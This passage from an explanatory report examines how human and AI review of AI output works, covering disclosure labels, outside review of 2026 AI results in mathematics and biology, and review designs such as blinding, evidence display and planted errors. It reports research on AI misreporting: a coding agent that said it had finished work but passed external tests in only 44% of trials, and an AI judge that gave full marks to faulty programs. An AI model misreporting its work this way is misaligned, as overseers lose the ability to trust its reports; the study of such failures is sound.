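A full account of a review is long, and six of Prajod's participants expected people to skip long disclosures. Many of the alternatives participants suggested let readers choose how much to see. These included a short notice with an information button that opens the details, and a longer notice with the AI's main contributions highlighted for quick reading. Of the 11 people who preferred the one-line disclosure, eight wanted more detail available on demand. Either design could include the reviewers' names, the checks they made and the items they left out.

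Readers would learn less about the review from the other ideas. A bar showing that AI contributed 30% of an article doesn't indicate whether anyone checked that part, and a single wrong figure can ruin a report that is 99% human-written. An outlet-wide policy statement would spare readers repeated notices, but couldn't show whether an editor had read a particular article. A "No AI used" label would make it clearer what an unlabelled article might be, but it would be hard to verify and wouldn't show whether the human author got the facts right.

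Participants also proposed a trust stamp, a badge for responsible AI use similar to an organic food label or the tick on a verified account. A stamp is quick to read and easy to recognise, and people would be less likely to skip it than a paragraph. But organic labels depend on published standards and outside inspectors. The badge in Prajod's mock-up reads "Responsible AI use verified", with no indication of who verified it or how. A publisher could award itself such a badge and put it on every article, including those nobody had reviewed.

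Prajod warns that disclosures could become dark patterns, designs that mislead people to benefit whoever uses them. Readers might notice a disclosure and credit the outlet with openness without ever reading it. No study has tested this, but 17 of the 34 participants said they would think better of outlets that disclose AI use, and two worried that outlets would use disclosure to "whitewash" it. A stamp seems especially open to this misuse because it has almost no content to read. It would be safer if it linked to the account of who had checked the article and what they had left out, and if someone outside the outlet could withdraw the stamp.

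## How has outside review affected the acceptance of AI results in mathematics and science?

Outside review mattered little when other researchers could check an AI result themselves in minutes, but a great deal when the result came with a thousand pages that few people could follow. Computer-checked proofs have reduced the need to trust a reviewer about the logic, but people still have to judge whether the computer checked the right statement, who deserves credit and how important the result is. Most disputes in the 2026 cases below were about those questions.

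### A counterexample that anyone can check

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a post on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* calls the post very casual. A friend had suggested the question, and the AI model Claude Fable had found a counterexample.

The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space at each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the conjecture says that the map has an inverse, so one can always recover the input from the output. Fable's counterexample takes three numbers to three numbers:

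F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) gives the two facts a reader needs to check. The determinant is −2 everywhere, and the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). The map therefore has no inverse, because that output doesn't determine its input. Checking the first fact is tedious by hand, but algebra software can do it almost instantly. Checking the second takes a few lines of arithmetic with fractions.

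Finding the map was much harder. For a typical map of this size, more than a thousand terms in the determinant would have to cancel, so Tao thinks a brute-force search was unlikely to succeed.

By the checking rule described earlier, a check this easy is worth doing even if an error is very unlikely. Nobody had to choose reviewers, because everyone had the whole formula. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it the same day with the proof checker Isabelle, and others used another, Lean. Alpöge worked for the company that built Fable, but his stake in the result gave nobody a reason to doubt it.

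Mathematicians then worked out why the map exists, and Tao rewrote the explanation in more elementary terms. The map is based on multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic has three linear factors, so it can be split into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, which is why three inputs can share an output.

The importance of the result remained open to dispute. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* quoted the mathematician Andrew Blumberg as saying that the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing", because there are many polynomials and machines are good at checking them.

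### A proof that experts had to read

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that this number grows only slightly faster than n. The model proved that some arrangements have at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, for a fixed ε above zero. In one version of the proof ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so someone had to check the result by reading the proof, which uses advanced number theory, rather than by drawing points and counting pairs.

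According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI chose the outside readers and contacted them privately, and no outside expert saw the model's original output. The readers saw an edited version of its reasoning and a proof whose presentation people had improved with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues published a shorter proof with individual comments.

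Not all nine of the named mathematicians checked the disproof in detail. Timothy Gowers wrote that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to do so. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI approached because he knew some of the relevant theory, said that it did not take him long to be convinced. MIRI, an AI safety organisation, wrote in its memo *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026) that prominent mathematicians had verified the proof. This is true, but a reader could easily take it to mean that all nine had worked through every line.

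Victor Wang, another of the nine, wrote that people might have been less willing to check the details if the proof had been a bit longer. Melanie Matchett Wood pointed out that one success doesn't show how often AI models produce supposed proofs that are wrong. She also noted that the AI's paper did not cite closely related earlier ideas, an omission she told Scientific American would be "professional malpractice" in a person who knew of them.

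Other mathematicians built on the result within weeks. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), by Will Sawin, one of the nine, gives a specific value for the exponent. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) continued that work.

### Why reworking a proof shows more than approving it

A reviewer who defers to the author can write "this is correct" but would struggle to produce a simpler proof, so a reworked proof is evidence that somebody examined the original. A reworked proof can also avoid the original's mistakes. The OpenAI model's argument used many prime numbers at once and had to control how all of them behaved. Sawin noticed that a single prime was enough, so an error in the model's handling of many primes would not have affected the new proof.

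3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and many researchers had assumed that nobody could reduce the exponent. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) reduced it to 1.9992 and also found a faster way to compute the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. For a million numbers, the new exponent saves only about 1% of the steps, before counting overheads. The result matters because much other work depended on the assumption it refutes.

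Anthropic's Claude discovered the algorithm. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who had tried similar approaches without success, then simplified, strengthened and extended it. They went beyond review by publishing the result under their own names and taking full responsibility for the paper.

Karingula and Lovett soon reworked the 3SUM result again, using large groups of AI agents to cut the explanation of its central step from about 18 pages to seven. In *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) presented a different algorithm for whole numbers that takes about five pages to explain. They also settled many cases of a related problem that Alman and Vassilevska Williams had left open. Even if the original algorithm had contained an error, the new algorithm would still refute the assumption about 3SUM, a protection that a second endorsement of the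 first paper could not have provided.

Reviewers who approve a result without reworking it can miss serious errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI checking tool, OSVerify, that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, though the main conclusions survived correction. In another case, GPT-6 Pro repaired a faulty proof and three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found an error that broke the proof. All the models that had written and approved it came from OpenAI, so a plausible explanation is that they tend to miss the same errors. These are selected successes, so they can't be used to estimate how often OSVerify, or the reviews that failed, catch errors.

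### What a proof checker establishes

A proof checker such as Lean is a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. Someone must first write the theorem and its proof as code, which AI models can now do. If Lean accepts the code, the theorem follows from the stated assumptions, no matter who wrote the proof. Claude could therefore use Lean to verify the main results of the 3SUM paper, even though it had discovered the algorithm itself. An AI reviewing its own work might repeat a mistake, but Lean would reject the faulty step. Anyone with the code can rerun the check, so it hardly matters whether the person who first ran it was independent.

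Lean doesn't check whether the theorem in the code is the one people care about. Suppose the AI that drafted the warehouse report formalised its main claim as "there is a region where demand is growing by 12% a year". Lean could accept a valid proof based on some other region, and the manager would still lose money on the lease.

Real formalisations can have similar gaps. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public attempt to write seven famous problems as code, warns that a two-dimensional toy model could satisfy its statement about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which is meant to describe the four-dimensional world. Until September 2026, one of the statement's conditions was also contradictory, so no theory could have met them all.

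The code can also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But a mathematician who trusted the paper because of the Lean proof was relying on an argument that Lean had not checked.

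### The quantum Yang–Mills committee

Physicists have long used Yang–Mills theory to describe forces between particles, but nobody had proved that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. One of the Millennium Prize problems is to prove this and to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", which roughly means that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had proved the first part. According to the company's statement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, the model produced a written proof on 9 September, and the Lean version was complete on 16 October.

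OpenAI asked the Nobel laureate David Gross to form an expert group, according to *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. Gross recruited Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI let the group decide when to release the material and made it responsible for ensuring proper credit for earlier work.

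The committee had a written proof of 1,147 pages and about a million lines of Lean code. It declared itself satisfied on 10 November, after 15 days, though reading the written proof at an hour a page would take one person about 29 working weeks. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the members checked whether the Lean code corresponded to the problem, and said of the written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. This approach was sensible because Lean had already checked the logic, and only people could check that the code meant what it was supposed to mean.

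Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) accepted the result in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, but found that OpenAI's proof did not properly credit the earlier human work it builds on. Mint reports that the proof uses techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, told Mint that with "ten Balabans" the problem would have been solved by the 1990s. The finding about credit is also modest evidence that the committee was willing to criticise OpenAI, which had set it up.

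The committee published the Lean code in November but at first kept the written proof private. It said it had a responsibility to check an important claim before distributing it. A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on releasing results had called for the immediate release of the details. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist and critic of the project, argues in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the secrecy left OpenAI's claims unchallenged for a month. The committee released the written proof in late November, citing the controversy.

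In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit also disputes that OpenAI has solved half of the prize problem. The official statement excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless its author also establishes further properties of the theory, and Woit thinks OpenAI's proof is the excluded kind. Lean can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what the problem's authors meant. Jaffe wrote the official statement with Witten and sat on the committee that accepted the proof. His involvement is a good reason to believe the formal statement is the right one, but it also makes the verdict depend heavily on a few people's judgement.

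The reviewers' independence mattered most before the code was released, when outsiders had only the word of OpenAI and the committee. Within hours of the release, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations of the proof, and they no longer needed the committee to vouch for its logic. Few people know both physics and Lean well enough to check the formal statement, so most readers will continue to rely on specialists for that.

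A company can choose its reviewers and still pick people who would prefer the result to be wrong. When OpenAI announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns the minimum time computers need to solve certain problems, it invited the scientists who had proposed the hypothesis to examine the proof. In an AFP interview, published by The Standard as *Shock, vindication, regret*, one of those scientists, Russell Impagliazzo, said he would have much preferred a human to make the discovery, so his approval would be hard to attribute to a wish to please OpenAI.

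### When the dispute is about who found it

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

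Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic had said in September that it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them. Both accounts could be true, because two teams looking for similar enzymes might find the same one independently. If people steered the agents, the enzyme system would still be real, but its discovery would show less about what Claude can do alone.

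An outside biologist could test the enzymes in a laboratory, which would be useful because their function was still unknown in early October. But a laboratory test could not show who found the system first or how much help the agents had. The evidence on both questions is in the Copenhagen team's drafts and in Anthropic's records of its training data and instructions to the agents.

Mathematics has had a similar dispute. Before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, the mathematician Buckmaster had been working on the problem and putting drafts into Codex. Smithsonian Magazine reports that he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer, though he stressed that he was not accusing anyone. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work in progress. The Lean proof can't settle the question either. Someone would have to inspect the company's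 records, and since other researchers couldn't repeat that inspection, they would have to rely entirely on the inspector's independence.

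## Which review designs keep reviewers independent and readers' trust accurate?

The best-supported designs give reviewers something to check the AI's answer against, such as original sources or a test result. Making reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the AI's can also reduce deference, but the quality of their own answer limits how well this works. Hardly anyone has tested whether better review designs make readers' trust more accurate.

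Most reports have no equivalent of a proof checker, so a lot depends on what the reviewer sees first and who pays for the review.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One design tries to reduce deference to the AI by having reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's, then decide whether to revise it. For example, an analyst would have to write down a growth rate before opening an AI draft that puts it at 12%, so they couldn't simply accept the draft's figure.

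Much of the later research builds on an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021). Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In three "cognitive forcing" designs, participants had to decide before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

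When the AI was wrong, participants picked the same wrong ingredient as the AI 64% of the time in the ordinary designs and 48% of the time in the forcing designs. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time in the ordinary designs and 27% of the time in the forcing designs. People without any AI picked the right one 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs prevented only part of the loss in accuracy.

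Across all questions, the two kinds of design did about equally well (57% and 56%), which suggests that forcing also made people reject a little more good advice. The three forcing designs didn't differ detectably, and the 16-point reduction is an average over all three, so it doesn't measure the effect of deciding first alone.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 US doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, which they used either from the start or only after giving their own answer. Doctors who answered first scored 82% and those who started with the AI scored 85%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who started with the AI did significantly better, by about 9 percentage points.

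This is consistent with Buçinca's result, because the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors in either group, so they had little to gain from resisting its advice. Having doctors answer first also left a useful record of how the AI changed their answers. After seeing its opinion, they improved their score for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants keep a similar record, writing down their conclusion, evidence and confidence before they see the AI's answer. The paper calls the effect on reliance an open question, because accountants might also stick to a wrong first estimate.

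### Blind second readers of mammograms

The largest studies of blinding come from breast cancer screening, where two people commonly read each mammogram. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used records from 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests after her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader saw no problem, blinding made no difference.

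Blinding the second reader had no clear effect on the number of cancers found. Slightly fewer women were recalled for tests with blinding, and 22.1% of those recalled had cancer, compared with 20.6% without it. But the screening centres weren't assigned to blinding at random. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded, and blinding can't have affected the first readers' decisions, so the centres probably differed in other ways.

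A Dutch study found a larger benefit from blinding. According to Cooper and colleagues, screening caught 83% of cancers when second readers were blinded and 76% when they weren't, but blinding also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. One likely reason for the larger benefit is how the two countries handled disagreements. In the Netherlands, a disagreement automatically led to more tests, so every extra suspicion was followed up, whereas in England a third reader or a group decided. Similarly, an analyst's independent estimate of 2% has no effect if the consultancy settles the disagreement by keeping the draft's 12%.

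Settling disagreements between reviewers takes time. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) studied 83,265 examinations in Scotland and measured how well pairs of readers agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A pair with an agreement score of 0.4 would send about 36 more cases per thousand to a third reader than a pair with a score of 0.8.

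The Scottish second readers started without seeing the first reader's opinion but could choose to look at it. They agreed more with first readers who were more experienced than themselves. The records don't show who looked, but optional blinding probably fails most often when reviewers feel least sure, which is also when they are most likely to defer.

Even strict blinding can't stop a reviewer from guessing what it hides. The English first readers passed about 95% of women, so a second reader could usually guess their decision. An analyst who receives a warehouse proposal can also guess that the draft recommends building it. A specific figure, such as the 12%, is much harder to guess, so blinding hides it better than a yes-or-no recommendation.

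### Showing evidence instead of explanations

An AI can help a reviewer by supplying the sources for an answer without arguing that the answer is right. The reviewer should then defer less and catch more errors, because they can compare the answer with the sources.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult two-choice questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each person saw eight AI answers, four of them wrong, with or without an explanation and links to sources.

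| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, participants found the wrong answers more convincing than the right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made participants accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, though participants still accepted over two-thirds of the wrong ones.

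Sources added about half a minute per wrong answer, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which is not always true of sources in AI answers.

Some explanations helped participants reject wrong answers by contradicting themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its own figures put the share at about half (213 million of 430 million). Participants accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers hadn't planned this, so the gap could partly reflect differences between the questions.

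Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared passages with AI explanations in the study described earlier, and their results support showing evidence. The 162 participants judged AI answers about science articles. The researchers had made 30% of these answers wrong. The last two columns below are estimates calculated from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates.

| What reviewers saw | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
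|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three relevant passages | 33 | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 86.5% | 40% | 2% |

Overall accuracy was between 81% and 86% in all three groups, with no significant difference, but readers would notice a difference in how often drafts that passed review were wrong. If 10% of drafts were wrong before these reviewers checked them, the formula gives an error rate among passed drafts of 3.1% with the full article, 2.5% with passages and 6.3% with AI explanations. The experiment put explanations at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the researchers had told the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. For answers that summarised several parts of an article, the full text seemed to work better than passages, though that difference could be due to chance.

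Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check sentences that an AI was unsure about. In this Google DeepMind study, an AI checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, and the researchers focused on the 280 where its confidence was lowest. When the AI's verdict was right, people who saw its search results and quotations judged 79.3% of sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, so the evidence did no detectable harm. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict as well helped more when the AI was right but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

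When the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and several people who were shown evidence judged the rest, accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But in a later round, people from the same pool judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly without help, up from 75.1%, and the evidence no longer made a detectable difference. Showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now lowered their accuracy. A firm that adopts this design would therefore have to keep testing whether it still helps.

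Reviewers may also neglect evidence when an explanation is available. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's fact-checks and could open the underlying documents in the same window. They named the documents as the most useful information in every condition, but used them less when the AI also gave an explanation.

### Asking reviewers for reasons

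Making reviewers justify their decisions in writing can also reduce deference. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, had 129 students write a short research proposal and then decide on eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were flawed, including one that cited a fabricated or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Students who simply accepted or rejected each suggestion accepted 65% of the flawed ones. Those who also had to write a reason accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, and they accepted just as many of the sound ones as the first group.

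Reviewers in Beck's emissions experiment did worse when only those who flagged a figure had to do extra work. Tao and colleagues asked for a reason whether reviewers accepted or rejected, so accepting was no easier than rejecting. That is probably the better rule for a review form, though writing reasons takes time. Many of the students' reasons were superficial, so a written reason doesn't prove that someone examined the work.

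### Planting known errors

A consultancy can estimate the share of errors its analysts catch by planting known errors in some AI-generated drafts and counting how many they flag. If some of the errors are obvious to anyone who looks, the share of those missed also gives a rough estimate of how often analysts defer to the AI instead of checking its work. This may not improve the reviews, but it can help the manager judge how far to rely on an approved draft, which the label "reviewed by a senior analyst" doesn't show.

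Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, used this method to check a set of software tests before relying on it. The tests caught 15 of 16 deliberately broken programs. They missed one that rearranged the user's list, because the test for that fault used a list already in order. The exercise also exposed another gap in the tests, which Gozel fixed.

Artificial errors can make reviewers look better than they are. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers on code for computer chips, found that artificial bugs hid how often the reviewers missed bugs, and recommends using real ones where possible. A consultancy could test its analysts with errors that clients found in its old reports. The test should also include sound drafts, because an analyst who flags everything would catch every error.

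Estimating an analyst's catch rate precisely takes many planted errors. If the analyst catches 16 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. If they catch 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. Each planted error takes review time, and someone has to make sure that none reaches a client.

### Names, rewards and training

Printing the reviewer's name on a report might discourage deference, since the reviewer has a reputation to lose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that accountability is one of the factors that seem to affect automation bias, but there is little direct evidence about naming reviewers of AI output. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 software practitioners, respondents wanted AI-written changes to come with evidence of testing and a person responsible for them afterwards.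 These answers describe what respondents want from whoever submits the work, so they don't show that named reviewers catch more errors.

Naming reviewers can also make them timid. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) argue in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* that scientific reviewers who fear retaliation may give hedged, borderline verdicts. They expect accountability and better incentives to encourage careful reviewing but not guarantee it. An analyst named on the cover has a reason to check the 12%, but also has a reason to avoid upsetting the client.

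The effect of a financial reward depends on what it is paid for. The small bonus in Beck's experiment had no clear effect. Paying analysts per flag would encourage false alarms, and paying them per finished report would encourage them to defer to the AI. Paying them for accuracy on a mix of sound drafts and drafts with planted errors would avoid both problems, as long as they couldn't recognise the test drafts.

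Brief training seems to help little. In Puppart and Aru's study, a short lesson about AI did not reduce how often high-school students followed incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT. Practice may help more. Raters in Jain's pool improved by more than seven points between rounds, although some of that could be because better raters were more likely to return.

### AI critics that assist human reviewers

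In one design meant to catch more faults, an AI critic lists possible faults in an output and a person decides which are real. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model trained to find mistakes in code. According to Jain and colleagues' summary of the results, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

Some AI critics now find far more flaws than human reviewers do. In *PRISM* (2026), a comparison of reviews of scientific papers, the most thorough AI system identified 64% of critical flaws, compared with 31% for the human reviewers. The AI systems also reported some flaws that didn't exist, all of them minor.

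Giving reviewers a longer list of faults doesn't necessarily make them better at reviewing. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews redirected expert developers' attention, so that they found more minor problems but no greater number of serious ones. The AI reviews also saved them no time. Reviewers might do better to finish their own review before opening the AI's list, although the study didn't test this.

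False alarms are the main drawback. The AI reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* rarely missed bugs but often rejected correct work. Suppose a critic flags 95% of wrong reports and 40% of sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 reports are wrong, a report that passes has only a 0.9% chance of being wrong, which is excellent for the manager. But the analyst has to examine 455 flagged reports, 360 of which are sound. After a few weeks, the analyst might start dismissing the flags without reading them.

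### Designs for AI reviewers

AI reviewers also need to be shielded from other people's answers. In Everett's trial, the AI had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's diagnoses. Yet its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it could see them, compared with 3% when it couldn't. As in Lijo's experiment, leaving information out is safer than telling the model to ignore it, and starting a new conversation takes almost no effort.

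An AI reviewer can also commit to its own answer before judging another. Gozel cites an experiment by Zhou in which an AI judge that reasoned step by step while seeing the answer under review accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer first and accept only a match, it accepted 1.2%. None of the 24 relevant default setups Gozel examined, from eight widely used evaluation tools, worked this way.

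In Gozel's own experiment, one AI model wrote batches of short programs, and the highest-scoring ones guided the next batch. Half of each score came from tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. On one task, merging overlapping ranges of numbers, a standard setup produced 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another that scored highly but failed hidden tests. The judge quoted the faulty line as a reason for giving full marks. When the judge had to solve the task before scoring, neither run produced any high-scoring programs that failed the hidden tests.

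For a second task, interpreting durations written as text, the judge's own solution was wrong. Committing to it first raised the number of faulty programs with high scores from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. An analyst who commits to 12% after consulting the faulty database would have the same problem. Gozel recommends first testing whether the judge can solve the task, a test that cost pence. A model's price was a poor guide to whether it could, as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the ranges task in all three attempts and Opus in one of three. These results come from only four small tasks, two of which showed no problem under either setup.

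Having a model from a different family review the output is meant to reduce the errors that writer and reviewer share. *ACT as Human* (2025) found that criticism from a different model worked better than self-criticism when AI models labelled data. *RTLReviewBench* recommends combining different models rather than asking one model repeatedly. The extra cost is modest, but models from different developers still share many mistakes.

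A practical test can expose an error that every reviewer shares. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents try to disprove reports of software flaws, using fresh conversations and different model families. Ten AI reviewers all agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a particular security flaw, but one test showed that the flaw didn't exist. The system now requires such a test.

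Tests are also a good way to catch an AI that says it has finished when it hasn't. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reports that one model submitted work in every trial but passed an external test in only 44%. But tests can miss faults too. Every faulty ranges program in Gozel's experiment passed the visible tests, because none of them included a case where the fault affected the result. For the warehouse report, the closest equivalent to a test is a script that recalculates growth from the delivery records. It would catch the 12%, but somebody has to obtain the records, and no script can test whether a ten-year lease is wise.

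### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

None of these designs helps if an analyst who lacks interest independence finds the 2% and buries it in a footnote.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a remedy. In their experiment, some factories received a randomly assigned auditor paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the auditor's measurements. The auditors' reports became more truthful, and false readings just below the limit became much rarer. These factories also cut their emissions, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

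The retail company could copy this by picking a reviewer at random from an approved list and paying a fixed fee whatever the verdict. A trade association could do the same for all its members. But the experiment combined several changes, so it doesn't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve without the repeat measurements. It is easier to measure smoke again than to check a forecast, which may take years to prove wrong. The factories also faced a regulator, while a consultancy may only have to answer to a disappointed client.

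Independent payment removes a reason to hide errors, but the analyst still has to find them.

### Two designs applied to the warehouse report

Return to the analyst who defers half the time, and to the manager who doesn't know this and therefore doesn't check. Now suppose that the consultancy makes the analyst estimate the key figures before opening the draft, plants errors to measure the catch rate, and tells the manager the result. The calculation needs these assumptions:

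- **Assumption:** Estimating first cuts deference by a quarter, from 50% to 37.5%. Buçinca's forcing designs cut the following of wrong advice by the same proportion, but in a different task and with three designs combined.
- **Assumption:** The planted errors are as hard to spot as the AI's own, so the manager learns the true catch rate. The manager also knows that 10% of drafts are wrong.
- **Assumption:** As before, a check costs the manager 40 and catches 90% of the remaining errors, and acting on an error costs 1,000. The cost of the designs themselves is left out.

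| Per 1,000 drafts | Chance that a passed report is wrong | Wrong reports acted on | Manager's checking plus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither design | 6.4% | 60 | 60,000 |
| Estimate first | 5.4% | 50 | 50,000 |
| Planted errors, result shared | 6.4% | 6 | 43,500 |
| Both | 5.4% | 5 | 41,900 |

Estimating first improves the reports, but 5.4% is still above the 4.4% at which the manager should start checking. Sharing the catch rate doesn't improve the reports, but it saves the manager more because they stop relying on a review that is worse than it looks.

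That benefit disappears if the planted errors are too easy to catch. If they put the catch rate at 70% when it was really 40%, the manager would calculate a 3.3% chance of error, stop checking and act on 60 wrong reports again. The benefit can also disappear if the manager tends to miss the same errors as the analyst.

The analyst's estimate saves 10 per report if the manager doesn't check, but only about 1.6 if the manager checks anyway, which may not cover the analyst's time.
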